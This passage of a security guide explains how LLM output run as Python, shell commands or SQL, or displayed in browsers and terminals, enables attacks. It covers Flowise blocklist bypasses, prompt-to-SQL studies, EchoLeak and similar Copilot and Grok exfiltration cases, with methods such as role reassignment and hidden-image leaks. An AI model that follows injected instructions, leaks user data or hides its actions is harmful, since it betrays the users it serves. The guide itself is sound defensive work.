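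Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which coordinates reports of software flaws, bypassed the list in version 3.0.13. One pattern was meant to block every import except pandas and numpy, but it checked only the first module named on a line. An attacker could exploit this without an account by sending a question to an application that used the block. The attacker's code then ran with the privileges of the user who had started the server.

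Someone with an account could attack even more simply by connecting the application to their own server in place of the language model and having that server return whatever Python they liked. Even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented this attack, because the attack did not involve a model.

Flowise fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-41264, in version 3.1.0, and the advisory appeared on 21 April 2026. Two days later, Trend Micro researcher Dre Cura reported another way past the list, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) confirms that the new attack worked on version 3.1.1 and again reached Pyodide without a sandbox. Flowise fixed this second flaw in version 3.1.3.

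SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-70477* describes a fix in which Flowise refuses generated code that contains any import, instead of listing dangerous constructs. This blocks an obvious way to reach the operating system, but it can't be sufficient by itself, because pandas is already loaded when the generated code starts, and its functions can read files and fetch web addresses without an import.

### Why blocklists fail for a programming language

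Version 3.1.3 also fixed several other ways around Flowise's checks. They depended on quite different features of Python:

- **Names that a program builds as it runs.** A program can join two halves of a forbidden function's name after it has started. The full name never appears in the text that the blocklist examines, as SecureLayer7 points out.
- **Letters that look alike.** Flowise's checker recognised only basic Latin letters, while Python converts many look-alike Unicode characters into those letters before interpreting a name. According to Rapid7, a forbidden name in unusual characters could therefore pass the check and still work.
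- **Powerful functions in permitted libraries.** Pandas can load stored objects in a format that runs code during loading, a route that Rapid7 describes for users with an account. Its ordinary methods for saving a table could write files to the server, as another Rapid7 entry explains. VulnCheck's *Flowise before 3.1.3 Prompt Injection RCE via CSV Agent* adds that a function for reading data could send the table elsewhere or contact internal services.

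INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a setup script that ran before the generated code and didn't go through either of Flowise's validators.

A longer blocklist would have caught any one of these, but it would still compare text, while the harm comes from what the text does when it runs. A general programming language offers unlimited ways to write the same operation. No checker can be perfect either, because Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will ever do something such as open a file.

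A checker can still be safe if it refuses everything it does not recognise, though it will also refuse some harmless programs. A blocklist runs whatever it does not recognise, and it can still reject harmless input, as numexpr's filter did with users' scientific notation.

Blocklists stop careless attacks and can catch a model's own mistakes, but they are less effective against an attacker who prepares. Flowise's source code is public, so an attacker can run the checker locally, try thousands of variations without sending anything to the target, and then work on getting the model to reproduce one that passes.

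### Commands built from tool-call arguments

A host application may run system commands even if it never asks the model for code. Suppose the shop's delivery tool starts a command-line program and gives it the delivery number, which the model supplies as an argument in a tool call. If the developer's code inserts that argument into a line of text and sends the line to a shell (the program that interprets typed commands), certain characters in the argument can end the intended command and begin another. This is the same problem as in the O'Brien example, but with a shell instead of a database.

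CVE-2025-5277 is a command-injection flaw in aws-mcp-server, a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard for connecting models to tools. Such a server treats a command's arguments as harmless, but an attacker may have chosen them, and the command runs with all the privileges of the server's account.

Shell injection, unlike the risk from generated Python, usually has a simple fix. The developer can start the intended program directly and pass each argument separately, without a shell to interpret special characters. An allow-list can then check the value, so that the delivery tool accepts only digits of the right length. An argument may still select a program feature that the developer never intended to expose. If the tool's purpose is to run any command the model proposes, separating the arguments achieves little, and the developer faces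 the same choices as with generated code.

Tools that don't openly run commands can also carry this risk. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) classed only 5.0% of the 1,856 MCP tools they examined as providing terminal execution, but they found sensitive capabilities in many kinds of server, including some for office work and design. For instance, a tool may start another program to convert a document.

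Shi and colleagues propose a defence that does not change the tool's code. It adds security guidance to the description that the model reads and has the model review a proposed call before it runs. In tests with 792 malicious prompts, attacks succeeded 0.13% of the time, a much better result than Flowise's experience with warnings would suggest. The defence could protect a server while its developers work on a repair. They argue that it also costs less than repairing each tool, and that code repairs are often incomplete. But it depends on the model making the right decision, whereas passing arguments separately prevents the shell from interpreting them, whatever the model returns. If a flaw can be properly repaired in a few lines, the guidance is better used alongside the repair than in place of it.

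### Safer ways to provide the feature

For arithmetic, the host application can use a small expression parser that accepts only numbers, brackets, the usual operations and perhaps a few named functions, and calculates the result itself. It rejects anything else, such as a reference to a file. The parser never passes the text to `eval`, unlike numexpr, which seemed to offer the same protection when LangChain switched to it. An attacker can still obtain a wrong answer, or tie up the server with a calculation that has an enormous result, so the parser needs limits on time and size. It also can't handle tasks beyond arithmetic, such as drawing a chart.

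NVIDIA's red team recommends that the application use the model's reply to work out what the user wants, then match that to a fixed set of permitted functions. In the shop, one function might take a product category and a year and return the logged-in customer's total spending. An attacker could call the function with the wrong category or call it too often, but could not make it do anything else. However, customers can ask only the kinds of questions that the developer has written a function for.

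Open-ended data analysis needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where generated code can run without access to the rest of the server. The shop could create a new one for each customer's question, put only that customer's orders in it, limit its memory and running time, and delete it afterwards. It would contain no passwords and have no network connection. A customer who took complete control of the code would gain some computing time and a copy of orders they could already see.

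Blocking a sandbox's network access matters most when the attacker and the user are different people. A product review might contain an indirect injection that makes the model write code to collect the customer's past addresses. Without a network, that code cannot send the addresses to the attacker directly, but it can still falsify a total or hide something in the result. The host application may display that result in a browser or pass it to another tool, so output from a sandbox needs the same precautions as output from the model.

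A sandbox may also have flaws, or its developer may leave an opening, as Flowise did with Pyodide. NVIDIA suggests keeping generated code off the server by running it in a WebAssembly sandbox in the user's browser. WebAssembly is the format that lets languages such as Python run there. Code from a direct injection then runs on the attacker's own computer, but code from an indirect injection runs on the victim's, so the developer still has to keep it away from the page's login data.

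Removing the feature closes the path completely, but only for people who no longer have it. NVIDIA noted that the vulnerable chains remained available in older versions of LangChain after the company removed them from the core library. A developer who wants one back can also write a replacement with the same flaw. For Flowise sites that cannot update immediately, SecureLayer7 advises removing or disabling the CSV Agent in public applications. This advice lets private applications keep the agent, so anyone with access to them can still attempt the same attack.

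## Output run as a database query

A developer who wants the shop's assistant to answer any question about orders can let the model write the SQL. Suppose customer number 5 asks which of their orders are still on the way:

1. The host application puts the question into a prompt, along with the customer's number and a description of the tables, such as `orders (order_id, customer_id, surname, street, status)`.
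2. The model returns `SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5 AND status = 'shipped'`.
3. The host application runs this text on the database, which returns the number 1182.
4. The host application adds the result to the prompt and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model writes that order 1182 is on its way.

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes the same sequence in LangChain. LangChain's ready-made prompt had fields for the question, the query, the result and the answer. LangChain cut off the model's first reply at the result field because the model would otherwise have made up a result. The prompt told the model to use only the listed tables and to fetch a limited number of rows. These rules helped the model write a working query, but none concerned who was asking.

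### What the customer gains

The condition `customer_id = 5`, which the model wrote, is all that keeps other people's orders out of the result. If the host application's database account can read every table, so can a customer who gets the model to write a different query. They could list the address of everyone who bought a particular watch, rank customers by spending, or add up the shop's sales for the month.

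The customer doesn't need to know SQL or the names of the tables. The model has the table descriptions in its prompt and can repeat them, and neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex, a similar library, had any safeguard against this when Pedro and colleagues tested them. A single query can also return the whole table, whereas a lookup tool with no ownership check reveals one order for each number the attacker guesses.

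### Why slots for values do not help

The developer wrote all of the search form's parameterised query, `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`, except the surname, whereas the model writes the assistant's whole query. The host application can still send that query through the database's function for parameterised queries, with no slots to fill, and the database will run it. Asking the model to include slots wouldn't help, because the model would still choose the table, columns and conditions.

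This limit predates language models. In 2006, Su and Wassermann pointed out in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* that slots for values do not work for applications that accept whole queries or parts of queries. One of their examples was Bugzilla, a bug tracker that stores users' search conditions for later use.

Su and Wassermann also gave the first formal definition of SQL injection, and it shows what the shop loses when a model writes the query. Their definition relies on the parse tree, the structure a database finds in a query before running it. This is a simplified tree for the condition in the search form's query, when a visitor types Smith:

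```
condition
├─ value ─────── surname
├─ comparison ── =
└─ value
   └─ string
      ├─ '
      ├─ literal ── Smith
      └─ '
```

The visitor's text fills the literal exactly. Now suppose a visitor closes the quotation early and adds OR, followed by something that is always true. The tree changes shape:

```
condition
├─ condition ── surname = 'Smith'
├─ OR
└─ condition ── (always true)
```

The visitor's text now starts inside the string in the first branch and continues through OR into the last branch. The only node that contains all of it is the top one, which also contains the developer's own text, `surname =`. This is an attack because no node contains only the visitor's text.

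In general, an application builds a query q from fixed strings and from inputs i(1) to i(n), after passing each input through a filter f(k), such as one that escapes quotation marks. The developer chooses a set U of grammatical units that users may supply, for instance literals and column names. The query is an injection attack if

- q is valid SQL, and
- for some k, the filtered input f(k)(i(k)) appears in q but is not exactly the text under a node of a kind in U.

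Su and Wassermann turned this into a program, SQLCheck, which puts markers around each input and blocks any query where the text between a pair of markers is not a permitted unit. They tested it on five web applications, each in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests, taking about 3 milliseconds per query. Other researchers had collected the attacks from published vulnerabilities, so nobody had designed them to defeat SQLCheck.

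There are two ways to apply the definition to the assistant, and neither is useful. One is to treat the model's whole reply as the input, which makes the input the top node of the tree, a complete query. Every query then passes if U includes complete queries and fails if it doesn't. The other is to treat the customer's question as the input. If someone asks what everybody in Mill Lane has ordered, the SQL contains "Mill Lane" as a valid literal but not the whole question. Under the definition, this isn't an attack, even though the query returns the whole street's orders. Su and Wassermann assume that the fixed parts of a query express what the programmer intended, but a fully generated query has no fixed parts to compare with the user's input.

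Their definition can miss an attack in which the input is a function call, because the call may fill exactly one node. It can also raise a false alarm when an application joins a file name and an extension from two inputs, since neither fills a whole literal. Ray and Ligatti showed both problems in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), and would instead count input as injected code whenever any of it falls outside a finished value, such as a number or a string. If the model's reply counts as untrusted input, this rule does recognise a generated query as injected code, but it classifies every generated query that way, including the harmless one that found order 1182.

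The shop's developer therefore has to decide which queries this customer may run, whoever wrote them, instead of asking which part of the query came from the user.

### The prompt-to-SQL study

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues call these attacks prompt-to-SQL injections. For *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), they built a small job marketplace with a chatbot and gave it a database account with full permissions, so the model was the only safeguard. In the main tests, they ran each attack 20 times using LangChain and GPT-3.5. LangChain offered a chain, which runs one query per question, and an agent, which can run several. The attacks also worked with LlamaIndex.

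| Attack | Source of the attacker's text | Success with chain | Success with agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Change a record | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read a whole table | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a table despite a rule against it | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Read another user's data despite a rule against it | Chat | 100% | 100% |
| Make the assistant report that there are no jobs | A job posting | 100% | 60% |
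| Change another user's email address | A job posting | Not possible | 100% |

The first three attacks needed no trickery, because LangChain's standard prompt didn't forbid anything and the model wrote whatever query the user requested.

Rules in the prompt had some effect. After Pedro and colleagues told the model never to change the database, it refused a direct request to ignore its instructions and delete a table. But it complied with the request when the message assigned it a new role and included an invented record of the same command succeeding. They also told the model to return only the data of the user who was asking. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a user whose ID was both 1 and 2, which matched nobody. When the attacker claimed to be user 2, the model left out the condition that had protected user 2's data.

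The most elaborate attack changed an email address. An attacker put instructions in a job posting, and a victim later asked the assistant about jobs. The assistant read the posting, changed the address in the database, then reran the victim's query and answered it normally. The attacker could then take over the account by requesting a password reset.

Pedro and colleagues repeated the last four attacks on other models. All four worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the last attack changed the address, but the model then mentioned the change in its answer or kept repeating the update. Pedro and colleagues attributed this to difficulty with complicated instructions, not to recognition of the attack. Two weaker models, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to use as agents.

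To find out whether real software had the same weakness, Pedro and colleagues hired two security analysts to attack locally installed copies of five open-source applications. Each analyst had up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. A smaller model that the researchers had trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11, with up to 40 tries at each.

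Two of the applications resisted some attacks because of their design. Dataherald's code blocked any query that changed data, so attacks that depended on writing to the database could not work. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, which ruled out the attack on the email address. The analysts did not have to bypass a prompt rule about whose data a user could read, because none of the five applications had one.

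There is less evidence of harm outside the laboratory. In a later article, *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), the researchers acknowledge that public reports of customers' databases being deleted this way remain rare. They suggest this is because companies disclose little and such systems are still fairly new. Deletion would be hard to overlook, but a customer who read other people's orders might leave only an ordinary-looking query in a log.

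### What newer models change

The models in the study are now several generations old. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on newer models in 2026 without success, which is good evidence that attack text copied from an old paper often fails now. It is weaker evidence that an attacker who keeps revising the text would fail. They did not do that, because they weren't trying to find new ways around the models' training. Pedro and colleagues also failed to reproduce the attack on the email address with GPT-4 in 2023, but they had succeeded by the time the final version of their paper was published.

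The test application also differed, because TicketOracle's assistant fetched web addresses and ran no generated SQL. The result therefore doesn't measure how often a current model writes a query it shouldn't.

It also leaves open what happens when a customer makes an ordinary request for data they have no right to see. Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested this without an attacker. They gave each model a question, a job role and a list of the tables, columns and operations that the role permitted. The model had to write a permitted query or refuse. The benchmark has 21,502 question-role combinations across 53 databases.

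Many systems that did well with unrestricted access did much worse under these rules, especially those built on open-weight models. They often wrote queries that exceeded the role's permissions. Sometimes a model followed the rules in its reasoning but still wrote a forbidden query. Extra training and worked examples in the prompt helped only a little. Resisting prompt injection and respecting permissions are evidently separate abilities, and a database assistant needs both if nothing outside the model limits its queries. Fei and colleagues want models to get better at respecting permissions so that assistants are more useful, but they leave enforcement to the database.

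### Four defences and their cost

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangChain and tested them against the seven attacks:

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the query and allowing only `SELECT` | Deleting tables, changing records, changing the email address | 0.7 ms |
| Rewriting the query to cover only the user's own rows | Reading a whole table, reading another user's data | 1.87 ms |
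| Putting the user's data in the prompt beforehand | Reading a whole table, reading another user's data | A longer prompt |
| Having a second model inspect the results | Both attacks through job postings | About 0.43 s |

Ordinary code checks and rewrites the query in a total of less than 3 milliseconds. Both steps work no matter how the attacker got the model to write the query.

The rewriting step is easy to follow in the shop. If the model writes `SELECT surname, street FROM orders`, the host application replaces the table's name with a smaller query:

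```sql
SELECT surname, street
FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 5) AS own_orders
```

The database runs the inner query first, so the outer one can only choose from customer 5's orders.

Putting a customer's data in the prompt works well for a dozen orders but badly for thousands. In Pedro and colleagues' version, the model could still request a query when the data in the prompt was not enough. To stop model output from running as a database query altogether, a developer has to remove the query step as well.

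The second model reads what the database returns and stops the process if the text looks like an attack. It caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. These figures probably overstate how well the guard works, because many of the prompts were machine-generated variations on the analysts' prompts, and the analysts had been trying to fool the assistants, not this guard. Pedro and colleagues expect that targeted attacks could get past it.

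Their first recommendation is that developers use parameterised queries or a fixed programming interface instead of letting the model write any SQL. The shop would then give up the open-ended questions that made the feature attractive.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

If the shop keeps the feature, it can combine three limits that do not depend on what the model decides.

A database role is a named set of permissions. The shop can create a read-only role, limited to the `orders`, `products` and `reviews` tables, and have the assistant connect with it. The rest of the website keeps a separate connection with wider permissions. The database then blocks the assistant from deleting or changing anything in those tables. This arrangement, which Pedro and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds almost no delay.

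PostgreSQL, the database Pedro and colleagues used, can attach a rule to a table that limits which rows each query can read, although they describe database permissions as applying only to whole tables. In the shop, the rule would allow access only to orders whose `customer_id` matches the logged-in customer. This has the same effect as rewriting the query, but the host application doesn't have to find every place where the table's name occurs.

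The customer's number has to come from the login system, never from the chat. If customer 5 claims to be customer 6, the model may write a different query, but the database will still return customer 5's rows. But developers often pass the customer's number to the database as a session setting, and in PostgreSQL an ordinary query can change such a setting by calling a function. The shop must block that function or keep the number somewhere generated SQL can't change it.

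Before running a query, the host application can parse it and check the resulting syntax tree, accepting only a single `SELECT` statement whose tables, columns and functions are all on an approved list. This applies Su and Wassermann's idea of a policy for grammatical units to the whole query. Parsing is also more accurate than searching the text for dangerous words. A filter that blocks DROP and TABLE would reject a furniture shop's search for "drop-leaf table", whereas a parser recognises the phrase as data.

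The list of functions matters because a `SELECT` statement can call functions that do more than read. According to *Words Become SQL*, public vulnerability databases include cases where attackers got around the read-only restriction on SQL tools.

The following queries show what each limit adds. The example `products` table includes the price, the shop's margin and the wholesale price, which the shop wants to keep secret.

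| Limit | Harmful query it stops | Harmful query it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | `DELETE FROM orders` | `SELECT surname, street FROM orders` |
| Rule for each row | `SELECT surname, street FROM orders`, which now returns only customer 5's details | `SELECT name, wholesale_price FROM products` |
| Check of the parsed query | `SELECT name, wholesale_price FROM products` | `SELECT name, price - margin FROM products` |

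The row rule doesn't protect the wholesale price because products don't belong to any customer. The parsed-query check blocks a query for it if the developer has left `wholesale_price` off the list of permitted columns. But a customer can still calculate it if the list includes both the price and the margin. Fei and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who isn't allowed to see salaries calculates them from hourly wages and hours worked. Their benchmark leaves out such cases because ordinary role permissions cannot express them. The shop has to notice that the margin reveals the wholesale price and remove it from the list too.

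A query can also do harm without revealing anything. If the shop has 10,000 reviews, a query that reads only a permitted table but counts every combination of three reviews would have to go through a trillion combinations. The shop needs a time limit on queries to stop it.

None of these limits checks the text that a query returns. If a customer asks what people think of a kettle, the model may write a legitimate query that returns a review containing an indirect injection. The read-only role stops the review from changing orders, but the injection could still make the assistant tell the customer that the kettle is dangerous or that the shop has closed. The second model that Pedro and colleagues tested can catch some of these reviews.

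Strict limits can also make an uncompromised assistant give wrong answers. If customer 5 asks how many people have bought the kettle, the row rule hides everyone else's orders, and the assistant may confidently report that only one person has. Fei and colleagues warn about such mismatches, and about customers who get no usable answer because the database rejected the query. The developer should also describe the limits in the prompt so that the model can say which questions it cannot answer.

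## Output displayed in a browser or terminal

A host application that never runs generated code or SQL still has to show the model's reply, and the program that displays it interprets the text. Browsers treat some characters as instructions for building a page. A terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, treats some as instructions to change colour or move the cursor. Even a plain text reply can therefore carry commands.

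HTML, the language of web pages, puts its commands in angle brackets. Suppose the model returns this reply:

`Your parcel is <b>late</b>.`

If the shop's code inserts a reply containing `<b>late</b>` into the chat page as HTML, the customer sees "late" in bold, without the tags. Other HTML tags load an image or start a script, a program that the browser runs as part of the page. If the code escapes the reply first, it changes `<b>` to `&lt;b&gt;`, and the customer sees the brackets as ordinary characters.

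Escaping is harder to apply in a chat assistant, because developers want replies with headings, lists and links. Models usually write these in Markdown, a notation in which double asterisks make a word bold and brackets mark a link or an image. A renderer then turns the Markdown into HTML. Some renderers also pass on any HTML in the text, including scripts.

### DeepSeek's chat page

In 2024, soon after DeepSeek released its R1-Lite model, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the company's chat page for cross-site scripting. *DeepSeek AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he asked the model for a bullet list of well-known test strings for this flaw, without writing any himself. The chat page inserted the reply as HTML, and the browser ran one of the strings.

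So far he had attacked only his own account. To reach someone else's, he needed the model to read text that a stranger had written, and DeepSeek let users upload documents. The full attack went like this:

1. The attacker writes a text file containing an instruction to the model.
2. The victim uploads the file to DeepSeek for analysis.
3. The model follows the instruction and returns active page content.
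4. The chat page displays the reply, and the victim's browser runs the script in it.
5. The script reads the victim's session token.

A session token is a string that the browser sends with each request to prove that the user has logged in, so anyone who copies it can use the account without a password. DeepSeek's page kept the token in local storage, which any script on the page can read. Rehberger's demonstration displayed the token on the victim's screen but didn't send it to another server, a step he considered easy to add. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging messages with him.

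This was an indirect injection, and the user was the victim. The file contained the script only in encoded form, so a filter searching uploads for scripts would probably have missed it. The flaw was in the page, which fits Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's finding that models usually carry attacks to existing flaws.

DeepSeek could have kept the token in a cookie that scripts cannot read. That would have stopped scripts from stealing it, but a script on the page could still have sent requests in the user's name while the page was open, because the browser attaches the cookie automatically.

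### Replies that other people open

Rehberger's first test harmed nobody else because only he saw the reply. A saved reply is riskier because a script in it can run when one of the shop's support workers opens the conversation, and the script can then use that worker's access to issue refunds. This is still direct injection, even though the victim is not the attacker.

The security company Quarkslab describes a test in which its team started with a low-privileged account, chained several flaws in a model and a web application, and took over an administrator's account.

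Developers should escape a reply when they display it, rather than when they save it, because the characters that need escaping depend on where it is displayed. Angle brackets mark tags in HTML, and an equals sign at the start of a spreadsheet cell begins a formula. If the shop escapes replies for HTML as it saves them, and a manager later exports them to a spreadsheet, a reply that starts with an equals sign can still run as a formula. OWASP's 2025 guidance on output handling recommends choosing the encoding based on where the output will go.

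### Images that load by themselves

A reply can also leak data without a script. An image on a web page is only an address, and the browser normally requests the picture without waiting for a click. The address can include extra information, often after a question mark:

`https://images.example/kettle.png?width=300`

When a browser requests an image, it sends the full URL to the server, which can record it. If an attacker gets the model to write an image URL that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's street in place of a parameter such as the image width, loading the image sends the street to the attacker. The customer might notice a broken image or nothing at all. A filter that looks only for scripts won't block the image.

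The attack is useful as an indirect injection, in which the user asks an innocent question and their data leaks to the attacker.

Willison (2025) calls the three necessary conditions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The shop's assistant would meet all three if it could look up past orders, read product reviews and display images from any address. Removing any one condition would prevent the theft, and the shop could most easily do without the images.

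### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams and can read the user's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw, and Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse their attack. The attacker needed no access to Copilot, only an employee's email address:

1. The attacker emails the employee some instructions worded as ordinary business text.
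2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and adds an image to its answer, with sensitive details from those documents in the image's address.
4. The employee's browser requests the image while displaying the answer, and the details reach the attacker's server.

Microsoft already had several defences in place, including a content security policy. This is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to limit where the browser may load images, scripts and other resources from.

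| Defence | What it was meant to do | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for incoming text | Recognise prompt injection | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Filter for links in replies | Remove outside addresses | It missed one of Markdown's ways of writing links and images |
| Content security policy | Block images from unapproved hosts | An approved Teams service would fetch outside addresses |

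The browser requested the image from Microsoft's Teams preview service, as the policy allowed, and the service then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the stolen details. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no clue to what had happened.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the advisory appeared on 11 June. The flaw's entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) classes it as "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements in Output Used by a Downstream Component". Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings reflect a serious loss of confidentiality, but Microsoft's also reflects effects beyond the vulnerable component and a slight risk of tampering.

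Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system, and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That seems too dismissive. Willison saw EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. It stood out because it needed no click and got past several defences in a row. But the known attack was also a demonstration by researchers, and neither Microsoft nor the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded any real exploitation.

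### Escaping and sanitising

If replies need no formatting, the shop can escape everything in them so that no part can become a script, link or image. In the browser, a developer can get the same result by assigning the reply to an element's `textContent`, which inserts it as plain text, instead of `innerHTML`, which parses it as HTML.

Formatted replies need a sanitiser, which parses the HTML and keeps only the elements (such as paragraphs, bold text and lists) and attributes on an allow-list.

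The sanitiser should check the HTML that comes out of the renderer, not the model's Markdown. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's link filter missed a Markdown notation. The renderer turns every Markdown notation for an image into the same HTML element, so a filter that removed outside images from the HTML would not have depended on which notation the model used. N45HT's *Hacking AI with Markdown* describes a similar flaw in DeepSeek, where a Markdown link could run a script when the user clicked it. DeepSeek responded by adding sanitising to its rendering process.

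A safeguard that runs only on the finished reply can act too late, because chat pages usually display a reply while the model is still writing it. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot's enterprise search. According to The Next Web, a single click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could expose emails, calendar entries and files. Copilot's safeguard wrapped the finished reply in a code block so that the browser would display any HTML as text. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that by then the browser had already displayed the unfinished reply and requested the image in it.

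A host application can avoid this by sanitising every update before the browser receives it. This takes some care because an update may end halfway through an HTML tag.

Sanitising does not check what the text means. If an injected reply tells the customer to ring a fraudster's phone number, the sanitiser will keep the sentence because it is ordinary text.

### Content security policies and approved hosts

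A content security policy can limit the damage when a sanitiser misses something. The shop might send this one with its chat page:

`Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example`

Under this policy, the browser loads images only from the shop's own server and one named image host, and scripts only from the shop's server. It also refuses to run scripts written directly into the page, such as one in a model's reply, so it would have blocked the script in Rehberger's demonstration. Developers whose own pages contain such scripts sometimes relax this rule, which removes much of the protection.

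The policy doesn't stop a customer from clicking a link, so private data in the link's address can still leak. It also doesn't help in a desktop or phone app that displays replies without a browser engine.

The list of approved hosts is the weak point. Microsoft's list allowed EchoLeak to send data out through Teams and SearchLeak to send it through Bing. On 3 December 2026, Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Each began with an email that could sit unread in the victim's inbox until Copilot retrieved it for an ordinary request. In one of them, the browser loaded an image whose address contained the data, and the request reached the attacker through Bing.

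The other two attacks used a link to a saved file and code that Copilot ran. In its documentation, Microsoft promised a sandbox with no outbound traffic, but the block failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft patched the attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers had also exposed EchoLeak, and quotes their view that "too little progress has been made". The researchers know of no affected customers, and Microsoft fixed what they reported. Still, EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, all within about eighteen months, each involved an approved Microsoft service that passed requests on to an attacker. Microsoft seems to have been closing individual routes without removing every such service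 from the approved list.

An image host is safe to approve only if it serves its own files and won't fetch or redirect to other URLs on request. It also shouldn't let outsiders see which URLs people have requested. The shop can go further by having the model return a product number instead of an image URL, and having the host application look up the picture. An injection could then make the assistant show the wrong kettle, but it could not put a customer's street into the image request.

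A large product may display output in several places, and each needs its own protection. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger got data out of Copilot through its HTML preview. Microsoft has since patched the flaw (CVE-2026-24299).

### Terminal control codes

Terminals receive text and commands in the same stream. The commands, called control codes, usually begin with the escape character (ASCII 27). For example, the escape character followed by `[31m` turns the text after it red. Other codes move the cursor, erase lines, change the window's title or create a link whose visible text differs from its address. Some terminals also accept a code that copies text to the clipboard.

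Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex can run in a terminal, and they read files that strangers may have written. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) includes both in its summary of the prompt injection flaws that Rehberger published in August 2025.

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to explain a downloaded project, and one of the project's files contains an indirect injection. If the reply includes control codes and the assistant prints them to the terminal unchanged, they could erase a warning or cover the command the programmer is about to approve with a harmless-looking one. A code that changes the clipboard could do harm later, when the programmer pastes what they think they copied.

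The shop's assistant doesn't run in a terminal, but the shop may still be exposed. If it logs the assistant's replies and an engineer reads the log in a terminal, control codes that did nothing in the customer's browser can take effect on the engineer's screen.

The simplest defence is to remove every control character except line breaks and tabs just before printing the output to the terminal. The host application can then add its own colours. Filtering earlier is risky because the model can write the escape character in a notation such as `\u001b`, which a JSON parser later converts into the real character. In logs, replacing control characters with visible symbols is better than deleting them, because engineers can then see signs of an attempted attack.

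Developers who want coloured output can allow colour codes and remove all other terminal escape sequences. This stops the output from using those sequences to move the cursor or access the clipboard, but an attacker can still hide words by printing them in the background colour.

### When the assistant requests the address itself

Sanitisers and content security policies can block an image request because the user's browser makes it. In August 2026, researchers reported leaks from Grok and Copilot in which the assistant, rather than the browser, sent the request using its own tools.

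Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's assistant. When a user asked Grok to summarize a web page, instructions that the attacker had encrypted in the page made Grok send the user's chat data to the attacker's server. According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026), the data included the user's name, approximate location and subscription tier. The attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%, but even 20% would be serious for an attack that only requires the user to ask for a summary. Adversa told xAI about the leak on 3 June and could still reproduce it on 19 August.

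Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. The victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website, and a prompt inside the link ran at once in the victim's logged-in session. The prompt could make Copilot search connected services such as Gmail and then fetch an address that contained the results. In one test, Copilot found a password in an email. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026, and Varonis has seen no sign that anyone exploited it.

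The user is the victim in both cases. The Grok attack is clearly an indirect injection. The Copilot link fits the definition less well, because the prompt arrives as if the user had typed it, but the attacker wrote it and the user never meant to send it. Varonis also demonstrated an ordinary indirect injection, in which the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page and the page planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. Changing the account's password did not remove those instructions.

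A perfectly secure chat page would not have stopped these leaks, because the attacker's address never had to pass through the user's browser. Adversa AI recommends restricting tool calls whose arguments come from fetched or decrypted content. This check has to run before the assistant's servers send the request.

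## Output used to make network requests and look up records

In the Grok and Copilot leaks, an assistant's tools sent data to an attacker. A tool that fetches web addresses can also contact machines that the public can't, because its requests come from the host application's server, which usually has access to them.

Suppose the shop's delivery tool takes a web address, and the developer expects the model to fill in the courier's tracking page. The argument is free text, so the model can put any address there:

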